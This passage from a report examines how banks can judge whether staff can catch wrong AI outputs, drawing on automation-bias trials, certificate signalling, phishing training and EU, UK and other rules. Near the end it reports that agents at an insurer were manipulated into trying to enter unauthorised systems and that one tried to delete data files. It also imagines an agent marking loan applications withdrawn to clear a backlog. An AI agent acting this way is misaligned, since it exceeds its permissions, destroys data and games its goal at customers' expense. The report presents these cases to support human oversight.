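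The other study, *The Power of Disagreement*, is a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. According to the university's own account, ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, extra scrutiny achieved almost nothing. One possible reason is that loan officers can learn things about a borrower that aren't in the model, while the recruiters had only the file.

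An algorithm may handle difficult lending cases better than people do. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, reports that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than those that went through human underwriting. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex ones, the human results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied credit lending, by contrast, considers human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

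These findings are compatible if difficulty and private information are different things. A complicated car loan may be hard for a person to assess because it involves many figures, which an algorithm handles well. A tiny firm without published accounts is hard for an algorithm because the figures don't exist, but a lender who has visited the workshop may know what they would have shown. For Aldermoor, sending the officer the borderline scores is therefore a poor rule on its own. It would be better to send her the files where she can find out something that isn't in the model's inputs, including whether those inputs are correct.

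### Whether explanations help

Many banks try to support reviewers by showing them why the system produced its output, as Aldermoor does with its list of the most influential inputs. For the joinery firm, the top line might be "strong sales growth: lowers risk". This accurately describes the calculation, and an officer who finds the growth strange can use it to decide which figure to check first. But an officer who had no expectation of her own will see it as a sensible reason to approve, and may become more confident in the wrong answer than she would have been without an explanation.

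This kind of explanation shows how the model used a number, but not whether the number is true. It can also fail to reveal faults in the model itself. For instance, if the model underrates the risk of variable-rate debt, the debt won't appear among the top inputs. The officer would have to notice the omission, which takes more knowledge than judging the inputs that are listed.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment explained the AI's outputs by marking each applicant's characteristics with plus and minus signs. The researchers based the signs on LIME, a technique that estimates how much each input pushed a particular output up or down. Users of the generic system could see a man receive pluses for being a man, and they had read the warning about discrimination, but the system still shifted their choices towards men. So an explanation that makes a fault visible doesn't guarantee that people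 will correct for it. However, the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt, because everyone who had AI also had explanations.

Knowing a system's overall reliability doesn't show which of its outputs are wrong. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew that their tool was right in 75% or 85% of cases, and they adjusted how often they followed it. The Financial Stability Board mentions confidence scores for individual outputs, which could help identify errors if the wrong outputs get low scores. At Aldermoor the score might well be high, since the document tool read the €150,000 clearly but put it in the wrong category.

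Generative AI makes the question more pressing. The older experiments used systems that produced a grade or a yes-or-no answer, but a tool that drafts a credit proposal also writes the reasons for it in fluent prose. Those reasons may sound convincing even when the figures behind them are wrong, so an officer who checks only whether the argument makes sense will often accept it.

Aldermoor could test whether its own explanations help officers find errors by giving them a set of files, some containing errors the bank has planted. A random half of the officers would see the explanations, and the rest would see only the recommendations. If the officers with explanations catch more of the planted errors and raise no more false alarms, the explanations help. If they accept more of both the right and the wrong recommendations, the explanations persuade them without helping them find errors.

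## What certificates and course records show

Suppose an auditor asks Aldermoor Bank for evidence that its twenty credit officers can question the credit model's outputs. The bank has never tested them on files with planted errors, so it sends a spreadsheet showing that they have all completed AI courses. Whether this is adequate evidence depends on what the officers had to do to complete the courses, and on whether people who can do that also catch wrong outputs at work.

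### What banks measure now

Many banks couldn't send even a spreadsheet. American Banker's *Banks and credit unions say they're growing more fluent in AI* (2026) reports a survey of 206 people who work at banks, credit unions and payments firms. In March 2026 they described how their organisations track AI literacy:

| Method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No metric yet | 27% |
| Qualitative judgement | 23% |
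| Usage and adoption | 21% |
| Training or certifications | 14% |
| Informal impressions | 10% |
| Productivity | 9% |
| Tracking of specific tools | 9% |
| Ad hoc | 6% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some people evidently gave several answers. None of the categories is a test of whether staff can find a wrong output, although some of the certifications may include an exam. Usage is a particularly poor substitute for such a test. Every application at Aldermoor passes through the model, so all twenty officers would have perfect usage figures, including one who approves everything without reading it.

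Still, 64% of respondents considered their organisation at least moderately literate in AI, and 75% thought so of their own department. American Banker's *Bankers say they're AI fluent, but measurement is 'ad hoc'* notes that most respondents thought their team was better than average. That could be true if people in departments that use a lot of AI were more likely to answer, but one credit union manager called the rating "an educated guess". At national banks with more than $100 billion in assets, 26% of respondents rated their organisation's fluency high or very high, compared with 4% at community banks with less than $10 billion. Staff at the large banks may be better trained, or they may just feel more familiar with AI because their banks use more of it.

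Most banks rely on impressions to judge AI competence, so a decent exam would be an improvement. It is premature to worry that they rely too much on certificates.

### Four kinds of record

Aldermoor's ticks could stand for different things. An attendance record shows that someone was in the room, or had a video running, until the course ended. An end-of-course quiz shows that they answered enough questions correctly, usually just after hearing the answers and often with unlimited attempts. In a proctored exam, someone checks the candidate's identity and prevents outside help. The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), for instance, awards its Risk and AI certificate to people who pass a proctored multiple-choice exam. A licence is an authority's permission to practise a profession, which the authority can withdraw. It usually requires exams and, in medicine, also a period of supervised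 practice.

In 1990, George Miller, an American medical educator, proposed a four-level pyramid for ranking this sort of evidence. At the bottom level, a person *knows* facts. At the second, she *knows how* to apply them to a case on paper. At the third, she *shows how* by doing the task while someone watches. The top level is what she *does* in ordinary work.

| Level | What it means for an Aldermoor credit officer | Evidence that reaches it |
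|---|---|---|
| Knows | States that the document tool can misread accounts | Quiz or exam |
| Knows how | Reads about a firm whose sales jumped without new staff, and picks what to check first | Exam with case questions |
| Shows how | Finds the insurance payout in a realistic test file | Scenario assessment, or the practical part of some licences |
| Does | Finds it in a real file on a busy afternoon | Review of her actual decisions |

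Attendance isn't on the pyramid at all, because a person can attend without learning anything.

Well-written multiple-choice questions can test the second level. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, wrote 25 such questions for schoolteachers. In one, teachers choose which of four tasks best suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The answer is brainstorming. A teacher who has only memorised the definition of temperature still has to work out where a high setting is useful.

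But the teacher has four options to choose from and knows from the question that temperature is the issue. Aldermoor's officer gets no such help with the joinery firm, because nothing on her screen suggests a problem. An exam can hardly test whether she would suspect a sales figure without being prompted, though it can test whether she would know what to do next.

A licence may be evidence of a higher level on the pyramid, but it covers a whole profession rather than the particular system someone works with. For example, a doctor's licence doesn't show that she can tell when this year's diagnostic software is wrong.

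### Certificates as signals

A certificate can be useful even if the course behind it teaches nothing. The economist Michael Spence explained why in 1973. An employer can't observe how able an applicant is, but can observe a credential. If able people can earn the credential with less time and effort than others, it may pay only for them to get it. This happens when

$$c_{\text{able}} < B < c_{\text{other}}$$

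where *B* is the benefit of holding the certificate and *c* is the cost of earning it.

Suppose an AI certificate helps Aldermoor officers win a promotion that each would spend up to 100 hours to get. Officers with a talent for questioning models need 40 hours to pass the exam, and those without it need 160. Only the talented officers will take the exam, so the certificate identifies them. Then the provider replaces the exam with a two-hour video and a quiz that allows unlimited attempts. Every officer now gets the certificate in an afternoon, so it no longer shows who has the talent.

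Most certificates are probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of all applicants are able, and 90% of them hold the certificate, compared with 60% of the others. The share of holders who are able is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 60\%$$

Aldermoor would be right about half the time without looking at certificates. If a bank makes a course compulsory and lets everyone pass, certificates lose even their small advantage over this rate, though staff may still learn something.

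Spence's condition also requires that the exam be easier for people with the *relevant* ability. An exam on AI terminology is easy for the data scientist who built the credit model and hard for the veteran lender, though the lender is more likely to notice something odd in the joinery firm's accounts. Such an exam separates people well, but it may give higher scores to those less suited to oversight.

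Passing an unsupervised quiz is weaker evidence of competence now that anyone can paste the questions into a chatbot. This is a good reason to pay for proctoring.

### The argument against relying on certificates

Some certificate holders must be unable to challenge an AI recommendation, as Vedanthi and Moorthy describe, and a bank needs to know how common they are. The argument that they are common is that certificates mostly record that someone has learned about AI, and people who have learned about AI still often accept its errors. Courses also do little to change how people behave at work months later. So a certificate is weak evidence that its holder will question a wrong output.

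Quiz and exam contents show clearly enough that certificates record learning, but the claims about accepting errors and about later behaviour need evidence. Nobody seems to have tested them on bankers, so the closest studies involve doctors, management consultants and hospital employees.

### Trained doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 registered doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy that covered the critical evaluation of AI output, so each had a licence and the equivalent of a fairly demanding certificate.

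The doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

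The averages understate the harm from faulty advice because only half of the second group's cases contained errors. If these doctors did as well as the others on their three clean cases, they were right in only about 62% of the faulty ones. Faulty advice would then have made them miss a correct diagnosis in nearly three cases out of ten. They would still have got most of the faulty cases right, although some may have done so because they never looked at the advice.

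The trial can't show what the course achieved, since all the doctors in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done much worse, or no worse. But doctors trained on exactly the right subject still showed plenty of automation bias, so a bank shouldn't treat a certificate from a shorter, more general course as proof of oversight competence.

Conditions at Aldermoor are better in that a credit officer has time to check the firm's accounts, while the doctors had about 12 minutes per case. They are worse in that people have less reason to look for errors. A system that is wrong half the time would soon make anyone suspicious, but errors in a bank's credit model are much rarer.

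Two people with the same certificate can perform quite differently depending on what their software shows them. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, which the researchers calculated from the output of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light hinted at which recommendations were wrong, so it may not have improved the doctors' own judgement.

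### Consultants who learned to write better prompts

Many workplace AI courses teach people to use a tool more effectively. American Banker describes one at Citi that trains employees to write better prompts for the bank's generative AI. A certificate from such a course may have little to do with oversight, even if it is accurate.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 Boston Consulting Group employees. About half worked on a case designed to mislead GPT-4, then the best model available. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The joinery firm's file is quite similar, because its sales figure looks fine until someone reads the accounts.

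One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to prompt it. Graders who didn't know the right answer also scored each recommendation from 1 to 10 on how coherent and persuasive it was.

| Group | Correct | Average time | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompt training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

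The 11-point difference between the two groups with AI could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). The difference in time is more reliable. The training may have made consultants more comfortable with GPT-4, so they checked its work less, but the experiment wasn't designed to establish the reason. When consultants were wrong, those with AI wrote more persuasive recommendations than those without it, so a manager who judges credit officers by how well they write up decisions could easily reward the wrong people.

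The training did work for its intended purpose. The other half of the consultants worked on developing a new shoe, which involved tasks that suited GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 and prompt training scored 5.86 out of 10 for quality, compared with 5.68 for those with GPT-4 but no training and 4.38 for those without AI.

The finding about wrong answers comes from a single case, which the researchers designed so that a model from spring 2023 would get it wrong. The study appeared in a journal only in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), and newer models might well solve the case. The consultants also worked with a chatbot, whereas Aldermoor's officer receives a finished score, so the result is most relevant to bankers who use generative AI to draft credit proposals. For them, a prompting certificate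 is not evidence of oversight competence and may even be a slightly bad sign.

### Behaviour months after a course

Security training provides the best evidence on whether courses change what people do at work. Employers send staff emails that imitate the phishing messages criminals use to steal passwords, and record who clicks the link. Employees don't know which email is the test, so the results measure their everyday behavior, which is the top level of Miller's pyramid.

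In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital group. All employees must complete an annual online security course with videos and quizzes. Those who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The odds of clicking fell by 0.2% for every additional 30 days since the course, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The hospital's completion records therefore did not help predict who would click.

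This comparison isn't randomised, and it assumes that the benefit of a course fades. Earlier studies cited by Ho and colleagues give some support for this, as security quiz scores rose after training and fell back within one to five months. But recent and overdue employees would also have clicked equally often if the hospital's course had given everyone a permanent benefit, and the study had no employees who had never taken the course to compare them with.

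Ho and colleagues did randomise a second form of training, which employees received immediately after clicking on a fake email. A control group saw only an error page, while four other groups saw advice or an interactive lesson, either general or about the email that had just fooled them. The trained groups later clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about the vacation policy fooled 30.8%.

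The small benefit isn't surprising, since employees completed only 24% of the training sessions and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking again than those who received one but didn't finish it. Conscientious people may be more likely to finish lessons, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished the non-interactive pages did no better than those who left early.

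In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues concluded that the same kind of training was ineffective at a large company and could have negative side effects. Ho and colleagues describe a smaller, later study by Lain's group. Training helped a little in that study, but no more than emails that only warned of the consequences of failing another test, so most of the benefit may have come from the reminder.

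Some of these results apply to banks better than others. The finding about the annual course is the most relevant, because banks often deliver compulsory training in the same way. The randomised result is little evidence against a longer programme with practice, because the training amounted to ten seconds on a web page. The hospital's employees were also busy with other work when the emails arrived, which resembles a fraud analyst's situation more than a credit officer's.

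Phishing tests also measure whether employees reject fake messages but not whether they trust genuine ones, and appropriate reliance requires both. An employee who deletes every email with a link would have a perfect record, because the tests don't count the genuine messages she deletes.

### Self-ratings and test scores

The evidence suggests that banks can't rely on employees to judge their own knowledge of AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a preprint, combined three studies in which the same people rated their own AI literacy and took a scored test. The correlation between ratings and scores was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. All three studies came from one research programme with German-speaking adults, and the largest reported a p-value that doesn't match its correlation. Without that study, the estimate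 rises to 0.107, which is still very low.

Markus and colleagues developed one of the tests in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025). They point out that self-rated and actual knowledge often correlate weakly or not at all, so AI is probably not an exception.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar among 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The self-ratings and the test questions covered the same four areas of AI literacy, yet the correlations between them were only 0.07 to 0.24. Some rated themselves too high and others too low, so a bank couldn't correct self-ratings by lowering them all by the same amount.

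Knowledge tests do better. Scores on the test by Markus and colleagues correlated at 0.58 with scores on another AI knowledge test, so the two measure something in common. Verí also describes a 20-question test of generative AI literacy that predicted how well people performed tasks with a generative AI tool better than their self-ratings did. That study had only 83 participants, but it is direct evidence that a written test can predict how well people use AI.

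Self-reports about habits also seem useful. Lau and colleagues, whose work Verí reviews, asked people about habits such as verifying AI output, rather than about their ability. People who scored higher judged claims more accurately when they checked facts with a GPT-based tool. A bank could use such a questionnaire to plan training, but not to decide promotions, because applicants would soon learn which habits to claim.

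### The case for knowledge tests

A century of research on hiring can be used to defend exams. In 2022, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed this research and estimated how strongly different selection methods correlate with later job performance. The correlation was 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, among the highest of all methods, and 0.33 for work samples, in which applicants carry out part of the job.

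These correlations are easier to compare as proportions. If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the share of people in the top half on the test who are also in the top half for performance is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

where *r* is the correlation. That gives 63% for knowledge tests and 61% for work samples, when a coin toss would give 50%. (Verí's 0.055 gives 52% for self-ratings as a guide to test scores.) Neither method is very accurate, and the difference between them is small. Anyone who thinks that a realistic exercise is obviously better than a written exam has to explain these figures.

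Part of the explanation is that Sackett's figure is for tests of *job* knowledge. For Aldermoor's officer, such a test would cover how the document tool treats one-off payouts, where the sales figure on her screen comes from, and who can recalculate a score. A general AI certificate covers none of this, and an outside provider couldn't write the questions. The review is therefore much stronger support for a test that Aldermoor writes for its own officers than for a certificate they bring with them.

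The studies behind the review also mostly measured performance by supervisors' ratings. A supervisor at Aldermoor sees whether an officer is organised, quick and good with customers, but not which errors the officer missed. A test could predict such ratings well and still be a poor guide to who will find the insurance payout. The same is true of work samples, so either method might be better for oversight.

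The little AI-specific evidence favours realistic tasks. Verí reports that Bogart and colleagues found a job-based scenario more informative about applied AI literacy than generic tests in a US Navy robotics training programme. But this is a single preprint about one programme.

Certificates also have practical advantages. Suppose Aldermoor wants to hire a credit officer from another bank. She has never seen Aldermoor's document tool, so a realistic case that uses it would put her at a disadvantage against internal candidates, whereas a proctored exam lets the bank compare them all on the same questions. A certificate also costs Aldermoor little or nothing to check, and the officer can take it to her next employer. Exams also cover more topics, since an hour is enough for dozens of short questions but perhaps only two or three loan files. With so few files, an officer's result depends heavily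 on which ones she gets.

There may not yet be a suitable exam for overseeing AI agents. In the 24 publications he examined most closely, Verí found no validated test that covers all the skills a person needs to control an agent. These include giving the agent only the access its task requires, noticing when new evidence has made its plan obsolete, and checking that it did what it reported. A bank considering a certificate in agent oversight should ask the provider for evidence that people who pass are better at these things.

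Failing a knowledge test is more informative than passing one. Officers who don't know that the document tool can misread accounts are unlikely to check its figures against them, but knowing this doesn't ensure that they will. Aldermoor could use a short supervised test on its own systems to find the officers who aren't ready, and save the more expensive realistic cases for those who pass. Aldermoor would need new questions whenever the supplier changed the tool, and should record which version each officer was tested on.

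## What laws and supervisors require of the people who oversee AI

Several laws and supervisory rules require banks to give oversight roles to competent people, but most leave the bank to decide what competence means in each role and how to check it. Some of these rules place the duty on the bank, and others place it on a named manager. Banks also receive guidance, which has no legal force of its own but describes what their supervisors will look for.

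### AI literacy in the EU

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and its duties take effect in stages. A provider develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, gives both definitions. Aldermoor bought its document tool, so it is the tool's deployer. It built its credit model, so it is both the model's provider and its deployer.

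Article 4 of the EU AI Act applies to providers and deployers of every kind of AI system. From February 2025 it required them to do their best to ensure that the people who operate or use AI for them had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this requirement on 27 July 2026. According to the new text, as quoted in a 9am.works guide for freelancers, companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

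KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), from a German learning platform, welcomes the change as pragmatic and stresses that the duty itself remains. One argument for the new wording is that the Act never specified what level was sufficient, so a company could not know whether it had complied. But a bank can now comply by offering a suitable course, even if some of its staff learn little from it. Article 4 was already in force and now requires less, although an online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, maintains that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The guide may be right about the dates.

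Neither version requires a certificate. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on AI literacy that organisations can keep an internal record of training and other measures instead. It gave that answer before the Omnibus, whose softer wording makes a certificate even harder to demand. Aldermoor's spreadsheet of completed courses would probably be good evidence under Article 4, because the article now concerns what the bank does for its staff rather than what they can do afterwards.

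### Overseers of high-risk systems

Article 26(2) of the AI Act is stricter. It requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Since the article lists competence and training separately, a training record alone is unlikely to satisfy it. But the Act doesn't specify how much competence is necessary or how a deployer should establish that someone has it.

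Article 14 comes closer to describing the ability. It requires a high-risk system's design to enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system

This nearly defines oversight competence, but the duty falls mainly on the provider. A system with a clear screen and a working override button could meet it even if no officer at the bank knew when to press the button. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. In the Joint Research Centre's lending and hiring experiment, a warning about the discriminatory system hardly changed how much people followed its recommendations.

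High-risk uses include judging the creditworthiness of individuals, but not companies. The Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from this category, so Article 26(2) generally won't cover the analysts who handle fraud alerts.

Aldermoor is scoring a natural person if the joiner trades in his own name, but not if the joinery firm is a limited company. Aldermoor uses one model for both kinds of customer, so the whole model is probably high-risk, and the officers who oversee it must have the necessary competence.

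The document tool may fall outside the category. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and the Act's introductory notes give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. Aldermoor's tool does something close to this when it copies figures from accounts. The strictest duties could therefore apply to the credit model, which calculated correctly, and not to the tool that misread the insurance payout. A sensible bank would still expect officers who oversee the model to know where its inputs come from.

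The high-risk duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists this delay first among eight changes for companies to prioritise. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require Aldermoor's credit officers to reach any level of ability, because Article 4 no longer requires one and Article 26(2) does not yet apply.

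### When human review counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A lender might hope to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign off each automated refusal.

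The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders scores for how likely people are to repay. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of the score and for the deletion of some data. SCHUFA gave only general information about its method and argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The German court hearing the dispute observed that banks refused a consumer loan in almost every case where the score was low.

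The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and reasoned that a score which largely determines the outcome significantly affects the applicant. It also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted as a decision, the agency could deny having made one, while the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

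The ruling is about an outside agency, so it doesn't directly settle the status of a model that a bank runs itself. But its reasoning depends on the score's actual influence, and a bank would struggle to argue that an officer who follows nearly every score without examining it is making the decisions herself. European data protection authorities had already written in their guidelines on Article 22 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

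The Court did not say how often a lender can follow scores before it "draws strongly" on them. A simple percentage would be a poor test, since even a careful reviewer agrees with an accurate model most of the time. The ruling doesn't require a scenario assessment, but good results in one would help a bank argue that its human review is real.

If Aldermoor's review of sole traders' applications turned out to be nominal, the decisions could still be lawful, but only if they fit one of the exceptions. If Aldermoor relied on the exception for contract or consent, it would also have to let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result, so it would still need someone who could review a decision properly.

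The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a similar right from 20 November 2026. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having a person sign off on the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

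### Personal accountability and assessed competence in the UK

UK financial regulation relies more on named individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016, regulators must approve senior managers before they start the job. A written statement sets out what each is responsible for. If a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise her personally for not taking the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

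The regime has no separate senior management post for AI. However, since May 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has expected some banks to make a senior manager responsible for their overall management of model risk. This applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

If a UK bank's officers approve hundreds of bad loans because they miss a fault in a model that they could have spotted, the head of lending may have to explain why she thought they were able to question the model. Evidence that they had found similar faults in test files would support her better than their course records. The law doesn't list the steps she must take, so neither is certain to show that she did enough.

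The certification part of the regime covers less senior staff whose work could significantly harm the bank or its customers. At least once a year, the bank must assess whether they are fit and proper for their jobs, which includes being competent, and issue each a certificate. This certificate records the employer's judgement about a particular job, unlike one from a course provider. The regime covers people who approve the deployment of trading algorithms, for instance, but may not cover an ordinary credit officer who reviews a lending model's recommendations. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification rules out of legislation so that regulators could replace them with more flexible ones.

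The FCA's Training and Competence rules separate qualification from competence most clearly. A firm must not assess an employee as competent until she has both demonstrated the necessary competence and passed any qualification the rules require for her activity. She may start work before then, but only under appropriate supervision. The firm must then regularly review whether she is still competent, taking account of changes in products, markets and regulation.

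That last requirement is very close to a rule against competence lag. But these rules apply only to listed activities, mostly services to retail customers such as investment and mortgage advice. They don't cover a credit officer who approves an €80,000 business loan. They also let firms choose how employees demonstrate their competence. A more general FCA rule requires firms to employ people with the skills, knowledge and expertise their responsibilities demand, but it doesn't set out the same procedure for assessing them.

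Aldermoor is a euro-area bank and so falls outside the UK regime, but it could copy this structure. New officers who have passed a knowledge test would work under supervision until they have also shown that they can find errors.

### Guidance in the US, Singapore and India

American guidance has concentrated on the people who test models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limitations and get it changed. A challenge's effectiveness depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Competence included technical knowledge and modelling skill. That standard suits Aldermoor's validator but is far higher than its credit officers need.

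The 2011 guidance did not set an exam for validators. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency clarified that it doesn't require smaller banks to validate their models every year, and said it was considering wider changes. A bank should check which version of the guidance applies to it now, and whether that version covers generative AI.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore published draft guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions in November 2025. They cover board oversight, records of where an institution uses AI, human oversight, and the skills and resources staff need. The authority proposed a 12-month transition period after it issues the final version. Its guidelines don't carry legal penalties, but it considers how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risk. An industry consortium convened by the authority added a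 practical toolkit in March 2026.

A committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India published its Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI (FREE-AI) in August 2025. One of its 26 recommendations is that financial institutions develop AI governance skills in their boards and senior management and provide continuing training for staff who use AI. The report is advice to the Reserve Bank and does not bind Indian banks unless the Reserve Bank turns it into rules.

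### What boards must know

EU banking law required bank boards to be competent long before generative AI. Under the Capital Requirements Directive, each member must have sufficient knowledge, skills and experience for the post. The board as a whole must also understand the bank's activities and main risks. The ECB assesses appointments to the boards of the large banks it supervises and can interview the candidates.

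Collective suitability allows directors to specialise, so Aldermoor could appoint one with experience of machine learning and others who know lending, law or accounting. But if the others always defer to the specialist, the board may provide no more real oversight than a credit officer who always accepts the model's recommendation. The directive therefore also expects each member to have the independence of mind to assess and challenge senior management's decisions.

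European supervisors' guidelines include a sample matrix for recording the board's collective competence. A bank could add a row for AI, but should not fill it in by asking directors how well they understand the subject. Verí's review found that people's ratings of their own AI literacy are almost unrelated to their test scores.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has explicitly required board members to keep their knowledge and skills up to date enough to understand and assess risks from information technology, including through regular training. This duty should cover much of the risk from AI systems. The act does not require anyone to test whether board members' knowledge is up to date.

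### The Financial Stability Board's final practices

The Financial Stability Board published the final version of its sound practices on 15 October 2026, after consulting on a draft in June. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes four practices for the whole organisation and eight for managing individual AI uses. The practices are voluntary, and a small bank with low-risk uses can apply them less extensively than a large one that relies on AI for critical work.

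The Financial Stability Board's June draft covered skills in more detail than most of the laws do. It recommended basic training so that all staff can recognise errors, unusual model behaviour and their own over-reliance on AI. It also recommended role-specific expertise for developers, validators, risk managers, auditors and compliance teams, and oversight training for boards. Training should, according to the draft, use incidents, near-misses and test results. At Aldermoor, the misread insurance payout would make a better lesson than a general warning that AI can be wrong.

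In the draft's case study on skills, some large financial groups gave directors and senior managers master classes and sent staff to AI "bootcamps". The groups then set targets for productivity, cost and staff capacity, none of which measures whether anyone became better at finding wrong outputs.

The draft also includes human oversight as one of its remedies when a supplier won't disclose enough about its system. A bank may monitor the system more closely or require stricter approval, at least temporarily. That is reasonable, but reviewers then have to do the most work with the least information. If Aldermoor doesn't know how the document tool classifies payments, its officers can't rely on a list of known faults and have to compare many more figures with the accounts.

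The final version changed most noticeably on AI agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the Board now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. It also wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. This mainly extends and strengthens the draft, which already mentioned approval for high-risk actions and for payments above a certain value. DIGIT reports a case study that helps explain the concern. In tests at a large life insurer, people could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

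The Board also dropped a recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt staff controls to them. In the final text, it warns instead that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Suppose Aldermoor tells an agent to reduce the backlog of incomplete loan applications. A junior employee would probably ask the applicants for the missing documents, but an agent might mark the applications as withdrawn, which also reduces the backlog. A manager who is good at supervising junior staff may not think to prohibit this.

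PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes a warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, so an overseer's knowledge of an agent can go out of date. Some banks in the draft's case studies "certify" agents for use within stated boundaries and record what the agents are allowed to do. A bank could use the same record to decide when to reassess an agent's overseers, for example whenever it gives the agent access to another system.

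In its response to the draft, GFMA (2026), the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, asked for the practices to remain based on principles and proportionate to the risk. It argued that authorities should not turn the case studies into prescriptive rules. A single exam would suit few of the people who oversee AI, but flexible rules also let a bank choose a measure of competence that its staff can easily meet.

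### What the rules share, and whether any requires a scenario test

Most of these rules require knowledge or skill suited to the person's role, and several also require the authority to act on it. They differ much more in what counts as proof of competence.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it addresses | Status and date | How it checks people's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
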